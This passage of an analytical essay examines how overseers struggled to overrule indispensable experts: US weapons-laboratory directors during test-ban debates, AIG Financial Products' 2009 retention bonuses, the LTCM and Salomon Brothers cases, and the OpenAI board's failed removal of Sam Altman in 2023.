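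The directors influenced the debate and the treaty, partly through officials who relied on their judgment. At a White House meeting in May 1978, General David Jones opposed a test ban on behalf of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers. He cited the directors' opinion that they could not maintain enough confidence in the weapons without testing, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee*. Officials at the meeting were already considering a fixed-length treaty, which the British had proposed. According to Leonard, the State Department and the government's arms control agency favored a five-year term to win over the Joint Chiefs and the Energy Department, which oversaw the laboratories.

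The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Public Interest Report* (1978) describes both laboratory directors as opposing the test ban, despite intense and constant competition between the laboratories for money and contracts. In principle, an overseer can use such competition to play rivals off against each other. The report also states that Livermore apparently felt obliged to warn the Joint Chiefs that it would resist a complete ban that the Chiefs were ready to accept. The federation campaigned for the treaty and had good reason to stress the laboratories' influence, but its account fits the pattern of bargaining as a bloc.

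The federation also found reasons to doubt the directors' technical case. Agnew had written to a congressman that, with ample money, no restrictions on materials and adequate nonnuclear testing, the existing weapons could be maintained without change for at least ten years, twice as long as the ban Carter proposed in May. In the same letter, he said the most important reason to test was to be able to keep designing new weapons. Bradbury, his predecessor, favored the ban and thought that the laboratories could check reliability in other ways. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance asked Carter why the laboratories had not routinely tested old weapons if such tests were so critical. Carter could not settle the technical question himself, but he had good reason to ask for a second opinion.

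Officials also worried that laboratory staff would leave. At the May meeting, Defense Secretary Harold Brown noted that a plan to resume testing when the ban expired would make it easier to retain staff. In July Schlesinger (1978), in *Memorandum From Secretary of Energy Schlesinger to the President's Assistant*, passed on comments from the directors and warned that under either a three-year or a longer ban it would "be difficult to motivate good people to stay". To limit the losses, he asked for "tangible assurances" that the country would start testing again. No group of scientists had threatened to resign. Schlesinger was predicting that designers would gradually leave if they had nothing to test, and a government could take that more seriously than an ultimatum, which might be a bluff.

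Carter gave some of these assurances. Brzezinski (1978), in *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC*, set the ban's term at three years and said the president would state his intention to resume testing afterward unless studies and a safeguards program showed that it was unnecessary. Carter wrote "ok" on the draft. But he kept refusing the laboratories' larger demand, permission to run tests in the kiloton range (a kiloton equals a thousand tons of TNT). Donald Kerr, a senior Energy Department official, had told a White House meeting that his department could certify the weapons' reliability only with tests of three to five kilotons. Kerr then agreed to a three-year ban without them, but in August he added a further condition, that testing resume automatically when the ban ended. Each concession made the next request more likely, as in the example of the company that pays once and then faces a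 second demand.

Other pressures explain the rest of Carter's retreat. His political advisers feared that a debate on the test ban would damage SALT II, which he considered more important. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010) also cites the collapse of détente with the Soviet Union, doubts about detecting secret tests, and opposition from skeptics in Congress, the laboratories and the Joint Chiefs. *Banning nuclear tests* (Kincade) adds that the argument shifted from whether the United States could detect cheating to whether its own weapons would stay reliable. That shift favored the laboratories, since few others could speak with authority about reliability. The directors probably helped shorten the ban, but Agnew's claim that they stopped it overstates their influence. Carter still sought a treaty after hearing their objections, and he put off ratification mainly for the sake of SALT II.

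### What the laboratories got for giving up testing

Fifteen years later another president faced a similar choice and got better terms. In 1992 Congress suspended testing for nine months. After that it allowed at most 15 more tests until September 1996, when all testing would end if other countries had also stopped. In the spring of 1993 officials asked the new energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, to approve all 15. She was a lawyer with no background in nuclear weapons, and her staff were astonished when she asked to learn more first.

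O'Leary invited outside experts to hear the laboratories' case, including the physicist Frank von Hippel and Ray Kidder, a retired weapons expert from Livermore. Von Hippel recalls in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (2019) that he and Kidder doubted that the tests met the standards Congress had set. The laboratories seemed to have no specific worry about any weapon's reliability. The only new safety feature they proposed was an explosive less likely to go off in an accident, and the Navy had already rejected it for the missile warheads concerned. A third outsider, Sidney Drell, still favored the tests because he thought Clinton would need the laboratory directors' support to get a test ban treaty through the Senate.

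Al Narath ran Sandia, the laboratory that designs the weapons' electronic controls and other nonnuclear parts. Von Hippel recalled that Narath then told O'Leary, in effect, that the laboratories could accept her position if they got as much money for not testing as they had for testing. O'Leary recommended against the tests. Clinton sided with her over his secretaries of state and defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and announced the decision on July 3.

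White House staff then insisted on at least $3.6 billion a year for the Energy Department's weapons program and wanted the laboratories to have great freedom in spending it. Each director listed the investments his laboratory would need for him to support a test ban. The new program, stockpile stewardship, used computer simulation and nonnuclear experiments to judge whether aging weapons still worked. Its most expensive project was a $3.5 billion laser facility at Livermore, a laboratory that some in the administration had considered redundant after the Cold War.

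Von Hippel opposed the tests and quotes Narath from memory, so the exchange may have been less blunt than he reports. But the budget fits his account. Weapons spending fell after the Cold War until 1995, when the stewardship program began. By 2019, spending was well above Cold War levels, although the number of operational weapons had fallen by about 80%. Von Hippel cautions that stewardship explains only part of this growth, and blames some of it on mismanagement.

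The laboratories were also involved in Clinton's decision about how strict the treaty should be. *Siegfried Hecker's Interview, Part 3*, from Voices of the Manhattan Project, describes a classified briefing for senior officials on what the country could learn from tests of different sizes. Hecker was a former director of Los Alamos. In August 1995 Clinton chose a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, with six conditions called safeguards. The first was the stewardship program. The second was the maintenance of modern laboratories that could attract and keep skilled scientists, which addressed Schlesinger's fear in 1978 that scientists would leave. The next three were the ability to resume testing, better monitoring of other countries' tests, and better intelligence on their weapons programs.

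The sixth safeguard made continued US participation in the treaty depend partly on the experts' judgment. If the secretaries of defense and energy told the president that they could no longer certify high confidence in a weapon type critical to deterrence, the president would be prepared, in consultation with Congress, to withdraw from the treaty and test. The secretaries would take advice from the laboratory directors, among others, before reaching that view.

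The Senate still rejected the treaty in 1999, by 51 votes to 48. Burr describes the laboratories' support as lukewarm at best. Von Hippel stresses that opponents also doubted the United States could detect cheating, and that Republican leaders limited the time for debate. Clinton had paid for the directors' cooperation without getting the treaty ratified, but he had kept the weapons program going without tests. Unlike Carter, he had directed the laboratories' work as well as stopped part of it.

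### How the annual assessment works

The safeguards led to a yearly procedure that Congress later wrote into law. It runs as follows:

1. Laboratory staff examine the weapons throughout the year. They take samples apart, run experiments and simulations, and compare the results with data from past nuclear tests.
2. The head of each laboratory assesses every weapon type for which that laboratory is responsible. Los Alamos and Livermore cover the nuclear explosives they designed, while Sandia Lab News explains that Sandia's director covers the nonnuclear components it supplies for every weapon. Other experts review the findings. The U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* also lets the government set up "dual validation teams" to evaluate warheads independently.
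3. Each September the directors sign their letters. As Mason (2021), in *The state of the nuclear stockpile*, describes it, the Los Alamos letter goes to the secretaries of energy and defense and to the chair of the Nuclear Weapons Council, a body shared by their departments. Directors must also state whether they think a nuclear test is necessary. The commander of US Strategic Command, the military organization that would use the weapons, writes a separate assessment.
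4. The two secretaries send these assessments to the president. They may add their own views, but the law requires them to pass on the originals unchanged.
5. In March the president forwards the secretaries' reports and the directors' letters to Congress, with any comments, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence*.

A director who has lost confidence in a warhead can therefore object without resigning. Suppose the Livermore director concludes that an aging part may cause a warhead to fail and that only a nuclear test could settle the question. She writes this in her letter, which both the president and Congress see. The energy secretary may disagree with the letter but cannot rewrite it. If she resigned instead, the country would lose her expertise, and her successor might be more compliant. The administration could still dismiss her after she signed,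 but the letter would remain, and the next director would have to sign one too.

If a laboratory director's letter reports a fault in a warhead, the president decides whether to repair or retire the warhead, order a test, or accept the risk. The law calls the letter an assessment, and a bad one doesn't automatically take a weapon out of service. It is a certification only in the weaker sense that the government relies on the directors' signed judgment to show that the weapons still work. Unlike an electrician, who can keep the power off by refusing to approve new wiring, a director can only make a fault very hard for the government to ignore.

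Directors also have their own interests. A favorable letter suggests that the stewardship money is well spent, and an unfavorable one may lead to demands for more money or new designs. The rules partly address this by giving others a say, including the military commander and reviewers from other laboratories. An administration could still pressure a director privately before the letter is written, but the law prevents officials from taking the easier option of changing the wording later.

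### Which form of power achieved most?

Among these cases, certification achieved the most. The president's need for the directors' signed statements of confidence helped the laboratories win billions of dollars and gave them a lasting right to object in front of Congress. Scientists who left had one comparable success, the founding of Livermore, but Teller owed that to allies in government who already wanted a second laboratory. Kapitsa had no such allies, and his attempt ended his influence. The scientists who left Los Alamos in 1945 and 1946 disrupted the program without changing policy.

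Scientists who could only offer advice had the least influence when the president could act without their agreement. Truman did not need the Chicago scientists to approve the bombing of Japan, and he could order work on the hydrogen bomb against Oppenheimer's recommendation. But Carter and Clinton needed scientists to tell the Joint Chiefs and the Senate that the country could safely stop nuclear testing. Few other people would have been believed, so the weapons laboratory directors were harder to replace as witnesses than as managers.

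The directors' signatures also gave them only limited power. They failed to persuade Carter to allow kiloton-level tests or Clinton to allow the 15 tests they wanted. O'Leary could refuse because people with enough expertise had examined the request, and because the laboratories would accept money instead. The bargain shifted control over testing to the president and gave the laboratories more control over how they would do without it.

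## Could trading firms and their rescuers overrule the traders?

Owners and rescuers of trading firms could close a business or replace the person at the top, but they had much more trouble cutting traders' pay while they still needed the traders. The best-documented case is AIG Financial Products, a unit of about 400 people inside the giant insurer American International Group (AIG). In March 2009, when the US government owned about 80% of AIG, the unit still paid its staff about $168 million in retention bonuses.

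### What the unit sold

The unit traded derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Its most damaging product was the credit default swap, which works much like insurance on a bond. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower defaults. The unit had sold these swaps on bundles of mortgage debt. As the bundles lost value in 2008, it had to hand over more and more cash as security under the contracts, and AIG ran short. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion that September, and the Treasury bought $40 billion of its shares in November.

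The government wanted the unit to unwind its trades, meaning to end them or pass them to someone else, but the unit could not simply cancel them. Insurance Journal's *AIG Winding Down Troublesome Financial Products Operation* (2009) explains that it had to find buyers for complicated contracts when few firms wanted any. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2011), a report by Congress's audit office, counts about 44,000 open positions in September 2008, including 67 trades with end dates more than 50 years away. Until a trade ends, somebody has to maintain its hedges, the offsetting trades that limit losses. Gerry Pasciucco, whom AIG hired to run the wind-down, gave this work as one reason to pay people who knew the portfolio.

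AIG put the portfolio at $1.6 trillion in March 2009. That is a *notional* amount, the sum used to calculate payments, and it is far larger than what the parties could normally lose. If two firms swap fixed for variable interest on $100 million and the rates differ by one percentage point over a year, only $1 million changes hands.

### How the owner found out

The unit created its retention plan in December 2007, before the rescue, because its losses were wiping out the pay that staff had deferred. SIGTARP's *Extent of Federal Agencies' Oversight of AIG Compensation Varied* (2009), an audit by the special inspector general for the bailout program, lists what staff received in March 2009. One executive vice president got more than $4 million, a kitchen assistant got $7,700, and the average was just over $400,000.

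Officials at the New York Fed first heard about the plan at the end of September 2008. In November the Treasury restricted the pay of 57 AIG executives, but none of them was due a payment under the unit's plan. Treasury officials learned the amounts and dates only on February 28, 2009, when the New York Fed warned them by email that the payments would "not be easy for Treasury and the Fed to defend". The auditors found no sign that Timothy Geithner, the treasury secretary, knew the details before March 10, three days before the payments went out.

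The traders did not have to hide anything to keep their overseers uninformed. AIG had about 630 pay plans and 60 payroll systems, and its own headquarters did not know what the company owed to whom. The Treasury relied on the New York Fed, which was busy with larger risks. AIG's headquarters and the Treasury both resembled the overloaded overseer in Aghion and Tirole's model, who has too much to supervise to learn the facts and so goes along with what others propose. SIGTARP thought the Treasury had missed an opportunity to insist on new pay terms in return for the additional $30 billion it was committing to AIG around the same time.

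### Two arguments for paying

AIG gave the government a legal reason and a business reason to let the payments go ahead. The legal reason was that AIG already owed the money. Its outside lawyers and the Treasury's both thought so, and the Justice Department concluded on March 27 that the alternatives to paying had little legal merit. Congress had also exempted agreements made before February 11, 2009, from its new limits on pay.

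This argument covers the kitchen assistant as well as the traders, since it doesn't depend on anyone being irreplaceable. Jake DeSantis, an executive vice president in the unit, used it when he resigned in protest at the outcry. *Power Point* (Shambora, 2009) quotes his comparison with a plumber who should still be paid for fixing the pipes even if a careless electrician then burns the house down.

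The business argument was an exit threat that the company made on its employees' behalf. AIG's chief executive, Edward Liddy, told Congress on March 18 that he was trying to prevent "an uncontrolled collapse" of the unit. He also said he would never have approved the retention contracts himself, according to Insurance Journal's *AIG Asks Financial Products Employees To Give Up Half of Bonuses*. AIG had set out the details in a white paper for the Treasury, and the blog post Emptywheel's *The Semtex in the AIG Retention Contracts* (2009) reprints the main passages. Its most alarming example concerned Banque AIG, a subsidiary in Paris:

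1. The unit fails to pay, and Banque AIG's senior managers resign.
2. The French banking regulator, the Commission Bancaire, may then appoint someone of its own to run the bank.
3. Under the bank's contracts, such an appointment counts as a default.
4. The bank's customers may end their contracts early and claim the cost of replacing them.

The contracts had a notional value of $234 billion, and AIG warned that unwinding them could cost tens of billions. They were mostly swaps that let European banks hold less capital against their loans. According to GAO, AIG expected these swaps to expire or end at little or no cost to itself, so the danger came from the default clause rather than the loans. AIG conceded in the white paper that it was difficult to say how likely the regulator was to step in. It also said that many contracts let customers pull out if the unit failed to make payments of more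 than $25 million, so not paying the retention money might itself have counted as a default. Emptywheel called the whole argument a ransom demand.

Even a skeptic could have decided to pay. If a default would have cost $20 billion, paying $168 million was worthwhile if refusing raised the chance of default by more than 0.84 percentage points ($168 million divided by $20 billion). But this assumes AIG had to pay everyone or no one. Only a few managers in Paris could set off this chain of events, and AIG could have made them a separate offer while it asked the French regulator which successors it would accept. A list of key staff, which banks' resolution plans now include, would have made those managers easier to identify.

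A better reason to pay everyone was to keep staff for the next installment, which the unit had promised for March 2010. The March 2009 money rewarded time already served, so it could not by itself keep anyone at work in April. But staff who saw AIG break the first promise would have had little reason to wait for the second.

Representative Elijah Cummings argued at a hearing, in House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *AIG Bonuses* (2009), that other talented traders were out of work and might have done the job without such payments. New York Fed staff believed they needed the traders who had made the deals. Cummings was probably right about the simpler trades, and a slump on Wall Street also left the unit's own traders with fewer places to go. But newcomers would have needed time to learn the portfolio, and AIG would have had to persuade them to join a widely hated company.

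### What happened when managers resigned

On March 20, a week after the payments, the two heads of Banque AIG resigned anyway. This tested the company's warning, though not in the way it had described. Mauro Gabriele and his deputy, James Shephard, cited the "current hostile environment", according to Reuters' *AIG says departing execs will help in transition*. They agreed to stay for a handover, and AIG opened talks with regulators in France and Britain. A person familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the French authorities were confident AIG would find competent successors (*AIG's Financial Unit on Track to Wind Down by Year End*). By the end of April Shephard had changed his mind and taken the top job, according to the Journal's *Key Exec at AIG French Subsidiary Persuaded to Stay* (2009).

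So the first step in AIG's chain happened, but the second did not. The white paper had treated a resignation as a sudden vacancy, but the managers gave the company time to find replacements. This does not prove the threat was empty, because both men had received their money, though they agreed to return it. Managers whom AIG had refused to pay might have been less willing to help.

Few of their colleagues followed. In April Pasciucco said that 20 of about 370 employees had quit, and at least ten of the unit's staff then reversed their resignations. He said the controversy had set the work back by weeks, but that the unit was still on schedule. Many more people left later, as GAO's figures show:

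| End of month | Employees | Open positions | Notional value of derivatives ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2008 | 428 | 44,000 | 2.00 |
| March 2009 | 362 | 28,000 | 1.52 |
| September 2009 | 257 | 19,200 | 1.16 |
| March 2010 | 233 | 14,300 | 0.76 |
| September 2010 | 212 | 10,200 | 0.50 |

*The winding down of AIG Financial Products.*

In the six months after the payments, the unit lost 29% of its staff, yet the notional value of its derivatives fell by 24%, the same rate as in the six months before. So the wind-down could continue despite heavy losses of staff, at least when they were spread over several months. It's unclear from these figures how many of those who left were essential. Some left because the unit sold a business or closed an office, and a shrinking unit needs fewer people anyway. The most dangerous work was also largely over. In late 2008 a company financed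 mainly by the New York Fed had bought $29.3 billion of the mortgage securities behind the worst swaps, and the customers had agreed to cancel those swaps.

AIG officials gave a gloomier account, telling SIGTARP that hundreds of employees had resigned across several businesses and that the departures were particularly serious at Financial Products. They were negotiating with the government over pay at the time, so they had an interest in making the problem sound severe.

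The unit took longer to close than Pasciucco had hoped, but the result was much better than Liddy had feared. AIG declared the wind-down complete in August 2011 and moved the remaining trades to other parts of the company, according to ProgramBusiness' *AIG's Financial Products Unit Closes* (2011). It had decided to keep derivatives with a notional value of $300 billion to $500 billion instead of selling everything, as TheStreet's *AIG Shelves Derivatives Portfolio Sale* explains. By then the unit had earned $4 billion in operating profit since the start of 2009, the Wall Street Journal's *AIG Profits in Wind-Down* (2011) reports. Experienced staff probably helped, but recovering markets would have raised the value of many positions no matter who managed them.

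### How much of the money came back

Public anger achieved more than the government's ownership had. Protesters visited employees' homes, some employees received threats, and members of Congress proposed to tax the payments heavily. Liddy asked everyone who had received more than $100,000 to return half. Andrew Cuomo, New York's attorney general, soon announced that 15 employees had returned $50 million, but he doubted he had authority over the 53% of the unit's staff who worked abroad (PropertyCasualty360, 2009).

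The money arrived more slowly than the announcements suggested. By the end of August 2009 employees had pledged about $45 million but repaid just over $19 million. Some who had pledged had left, and before repaying, others wanted to know whether they would receive the March 2010 payment. Employees eventually returned or gave up more than $45 million, about 27% of the total, according to SIGTARP's *The Special Master's Determinations for Executive Compensation of Companies Receiving Exceptional Assistance* (2012).

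In a letter quoted in Emptywheel's *AIG* (2009), Cuomo also reported that 11 people who had received at least $1 million for "retention" no longer worked at AIG. Liddy explained that some employees had left after winding down their part of the business. For them the award was a completion bonus, which is sensible for employees whose jobs end when the work is done, but harder to defend as a way of keeping a firm's experts.

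### What the Special Master could cut

In June 2009 the Treasury appointed Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer, as Special Master to oversee pay at seven rescued companies. He set the pay of the 25 best-paid employees at each company and approved the pay structure for the next 75. He could not cancel awards promised before February 11, 2009, including $198 million that Financial Products still had to pay its staff in March 2010.

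Feinberg therefore cut what he could. Five of the AIG employees whose pay he controlled worked at Financial Products and were due retention awards of up to about $4.7 million. He froze their salaries at 2007 levels, between $100,000 and $178,000, and gave them no stock for 2009. He also asked AIG to convert future cash awards into stock, as Citigroup and Bank of America had agreed to do, but AIG refused. Its new chief executive, Robert Benmosche, later told the auditors: "We succeeded in keeping all retention payments. The penalty was very low salaries." In 2010 Feinberg approved more than $3 million in stock for each of four Financial Products employees, although he kept most of the unit's cash salaries frozen.

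The companies kept warning Feinberg that their best people would leave. Other Treasury officials told him to be careful because AIG owed the government so much money. One of them, Jim Millstein, argued that rating agencies might downgrade AIG's credit if it lost its chief financial officer. Feinberg made some concession, and the officer stayed. In this argument, as in the white paper, one person's departure was dangerous because of how an outside body might respond. SIGTARP concluded that Feinberg could not effectively rein in excessive pay, because his most important goal was to get the companies to repay the government.

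Feinberg cut pay at AIG, and five of the 13 employees there whose 2009 pay he set had left by 2010. Across the five companies still under his control, 88 of the 104 employees whose pay he set stayed, or 85%. Feinberg cited the 85% as the share of people who had threatened to leave and then stayed, but it covers everyone whose pay he set, including those who made no threat. The auditors also objected that it left out Citigroup, Bank of America and anyone who had quit before his first decisions. Benmosche objected that a company can keep its people and still lose "their hearts and minds", with some staying only because they have no better job.

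The employees lost their power over AIG once it no longer needed their work, though they could still sue. In December 2022 AIG put what remained of the unit into bankruptcy, as Financial News' *AIG to close infamous financial crisis unit for good* reports. Former staff complained that the unit had never repaid what it owed them. The unit's bankruptcy plan offered them $1 million in total, according to Insurance Business' *Ex-AIG unit employees allege bankruptcy "abuse"*.

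### Rescuers who understood the trades

The banks that rescued Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 got much firmer control. The hedge fund had borrowed heavily to bet that the prices of similar securities would move closer together. They moved apart, and the fund lost more than $4 billion in a few months. The New York Fed feared that a sudden collapse would spread losses through the markets, so it brought the fund's main trading partners together but put in no money. On September 23, fourteen institutions agreed to contribute about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund. The existing owners, including the partners who ran it, kept 10%.

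The partners had turned down a harsher rescue offer that same day. Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway, the investment bank Goldman Sachs and AIG offered $250 million for the fund and promised to put in $3.75 billion more, but the partners would have lost control. John Meriwether, who led them, replied that he could not accept without his investors' consent, and the offer expired within the hour. His legal right to refuse helped him at that moment, rather than any threat to walk out.

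The fourteen institutions kept the partners on because the partners knew the positions, but appointed an oversight committee with authority over the fund's strategy and risks. The committee's representatives worked in the fund's offices while the partners managed the trades day to day. The fund gradually sold its positions, repaid the institutions with a modest profit and closed in early 2000. By then, Meriwether and several colleagues had started another fund.

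This went more smoothly than at AIG because the rescuers were trading firms themselves and could check what the partners told them. They also settled who would be in charge before handing over the money, whereas the government rescued AIG first and then discovered what the company had promised its staff. The partners had little leverage, since they had just presided over a famous failure and lost much of their own wealth in it. The rescuers still relied on the people who had caused the losses, and although they had the power to direct the work, they chose not to test whether someone else could do it.

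### Salomon Brothers' two fights

Meriwether and several of his partners had come from Salomon Brothers, an investment bank whose owners won a dispute over who ran the firm but later lost one over pay. In 1990 and 1991, Paul Mozer, the head of Salomon's government bond desk, submitted false bids at Treasury auctions in customers' names, which let Salomon get around a rule limiting any one bidder to 35% of an auction. Senior executives learned of one false bid in April 1991 but did not tell the authorities until August.

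The chairman and the president resigned, and on August 18 Buffett, whose company had invested $700 million in Salomon, became interim chairman. That morning the Treasury had announced that it was barring the firm from its auctions. Buffett persuaded officials to let it keep bidding for its own account. He later said he had warned that he would not take the job if the full ban stood, and that the firm would probably fail. For a few hours the key person was an outsider, because regulators and lenders trusted Buffett and hardly anyone else could have reassured them. Salomon dismissed Mozer and paid $290 million in 1992 to settle the case.

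The traders did not revolt to save their bosses. Meriwether, Mozer's superior, also resigned in August 1991, and within a few years several of Salomon's most profitable traders had left to join his new hedge fund.

In late 1994, at the end of a bad year, Salomon announced a plan to link client-facing managing directors' pay more closely to shareholders' returns. Many of them faced large cuts. Senior people kept leaving for competitors, and in 1995 the firm withdrew the plan. Those leaving could each accept an offer separately, without a joint letter or one employer willing to hire them all, and each departure gave the firm more reason to expect others. Buffett had helped replace Salomon's leadership over a weekend, but neither he nor the new managers could impose lower pay on people whom rivals wanted to hire.

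### How much expertise travels?

Those rivals may not have got what they paid for. Boris Groysberg of Harvard Business School studied 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 investment banks between 1988 and 1996. Analysts counted as stars if the magazine *Institutional Investor* ranked them among the best in an annual poll of money managers. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria reported in *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004) that nearly half of the stars who moved did worse the following year, and that performance fell by about 20% on average.

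Groysberg, Lee and Nanda found in *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008) that star analysts who changed banks performed worse for at least five years, though this depended on where they went and with whom. The decline was largest for those who moved alone or joined a bank with weaker resources. Those who moved between similar banks did worse for two years. Those who joined a stronger bank or took teammates along showed no significant decline. Much of what looked like individual talent therefore seems to have come from colleagues and from the bank's research and sales staff.

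Applying this evidence to traders requires some care. Analysts write reports for clients, and a poll of clients partly measures how well a bank promotes its people. Stars may also change jobs just after an unusually good year, in which case some of the decline would have happened even if they had stayed.

Still, the study helps explain which threats to leave an employer should fear. A star who would perform worse elsewhere can make a credible threat if a rival doesn't know this and offers her much more money. If rivals learn to expect the drop in performance, they should bid less for individuals and more for whole teams, so an offer that covers the team is the more serious threat.

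Groysberg's results are about what the new employer gains, but the old employer may lose far more. At Financial Products, detailed knowledge of one portfolio was valuable to AIG and of little use to most other firms. Someone with such knowledge can be hard to replace and still have poor offers elsewhere. The owner then has room to bargain, provided it learns that it depends on that person before the payments fall due.

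## Why did OpenAI's board fail to remove its chief executive in 2023?

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but it took him back within five days because almost all of the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft offered to employ them all. Much of the evidence comes from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, accused its leaders of abandoning their charitable mission. The case produced sworn depositions, private text messages and three weeks of trial testimony in the spring of 2026. Most of the witnesses had taken a side in the crisis and were describing it at least about two years later.

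### What the board could legally do

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it set up a company that could take investment and pay investors limited profits, and put the nonprofit's board in control of it. The company asked investors and employees to accept in writing that its charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake, according to *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023).

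A nonprofit has no owners who could vote out its directors. Its board chooses the chief executive and judges the results, but does not manage the organization day to day. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), David Schizer, a law professor paid by Musk's side to testify, told the jury that a board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in the company but had no seat on the board. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, found that Microsoft had a contractual veto over "Major Decisions" such as a merger or a dissolution. Nothing suggests that the veto covered the choice of chief executive.

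In November 2023 the board had three insiders and three outsiders. The insiders were Altman, Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it became feasible only after several other directors had left. At the outsiders' request, he wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

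### The five days

GeekWire's account and the trial testimony give this order of events:

- Thursday, November 16: Sutskever and the three outsiders sign a document dismissing Altman. That night they tell Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she will be interim chief executive.
- Friday, November 17: Murati warns Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors tell Altman at noon. They also remove Brockman from the board. By night Brockman, the head of research and a handful of other researchers have resigned.
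- Saturday, November 18: Microsoft prepares a new subsidiary that could employ OpenAI's staff.
- Sunday, November 19: Talks on Altman's return fail. The directors replace Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, and Nadella announces that Altman and key colleagues can join Microsoft.
- Monday, November 20: The staff letter becomes public, with Sutskever among the signers.
- Tuesday, November 21: Altman discusses possible new directors with Microsoft. Late that night OpenAI announces his return.

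### What the signatures meant

More than 750 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees eventually signed the letter (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). In the text that Neowin printed, the signers said they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, but two sentences later they said they "will take this step imminently" unless all the directors resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman returned. Someone who signed and then stayed could have pointed to the first statement, so the directors had to guess how many people would leave.

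Murati's name came first on the letter, although she had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo. Sutskever, who had accused Altman of lying and voted to dismiss him, also signed the letter, threatening to leave unless Altman came back. He testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). The Mendocino Voice reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety.

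The letter is therefore better evidence of how many people wanted the company to survive the crisis intact than of how many thought Altman should run it. Many did support him. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had contacted Altman and Brockman to express loyalty and say they would resign. But fear of collapse grows as more people sign. An employee with doubts about Altman might refuse to sign when 50 colleagues had done so and agree when 600 had, because by then it looked as if the company would collapse without him.

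A convincing plan to keep the company going might have won back signers who mainly feared a collapse, but those loyal to Altman would have accepted only his return. The directors had no such plan to offer, and they couldn't tell from the number of signatures how many signers were in each group.

### A job for everyone

Staff who want to leave together usually struggle to find one employer that will hire them all. Microsoft solved this about 32 hours after the directors told Altman he was fired. At 8:25 p.m. on Saturday, Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. Smith had the papers for a subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. ready to file when the state office opened on Monday. Microsoft could then fund it and support Altman "in whatever way is needed".

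Nadella confirmed in a deposition that Microsoft had estimated it would cost roughly $25 billion to take in the OpenAI team and match the employees' pay and unvested shares, GeekWire reports. The American Bazaar gives nearly the same figure from his trial testimony, although Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* attributes the estimate to one of OpenAI's co-founders. The $25 billion comes to about $32 million for each of 770 people and is almost twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

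Microsoft might not have spent that much. Once the staff had resigned, they would have had no company to go back to, so Microsoft could have bargained harder or hired fewer of them. But it had strong reasons to take most of them. Nadella testified that Microsoft had taken on "a massive dependency" on OpenAI by outsourcing much of its core AI development, according to GeekWire. He did not want to hire the staff, but he said the worst outcome would have been for them to join Microsoft's competitors. Altman's colleagues were already discussing a new company, and Marc Benioff, head of the software firm Salesforce, had publicly offered to match any OpenAI employee's pay.

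Unlike Salesforce, Microsoft owned the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and had a license to much of its technology, so a team that moved there could have carried on with much the same work. In an interview at the time, Nadella said of OpenAI that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that he later said he had meant the technology and was trying to calm customers. His remark would have been equally reassuring to an employee deciding whether to resign.

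Toner testified that the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. She said it made the employees' threats much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). Her testimony is the best direct evidence of why the directors gave way, though she had lost her seat as a result and had reason to stress outside pressure over the board's own mistakes. Microsoft did not have to pay any of the $25 billion, because Altman's return meant there was nobody for it to hire.

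### Could the board have run OpenAI without them?

The directors looked for another way to run the company and held a call over the weekend with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival lab founded by former OpenAI employees. They discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over the leadership, which might have made its chief executive, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI. Sutskever testified that he did not know which side had approached the other first. He was very unhappy with the merger idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner called it "an option worth considering" among difficult ones, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026). Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended very quickly.

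A merger with Anthropic was the only known plan that would have replaced the staff the board was about to lose. Anthropic's researchers built similar models, and some had worked on OpenAI's earlier ones, but they would have needed time to learn OpenAI's current systems and had their own company to run. Microsoft could probably also have blocked the deal, since its veto covered mergers. Shear, the new interim chief executive, could fill Altman's position but brought no research staff.

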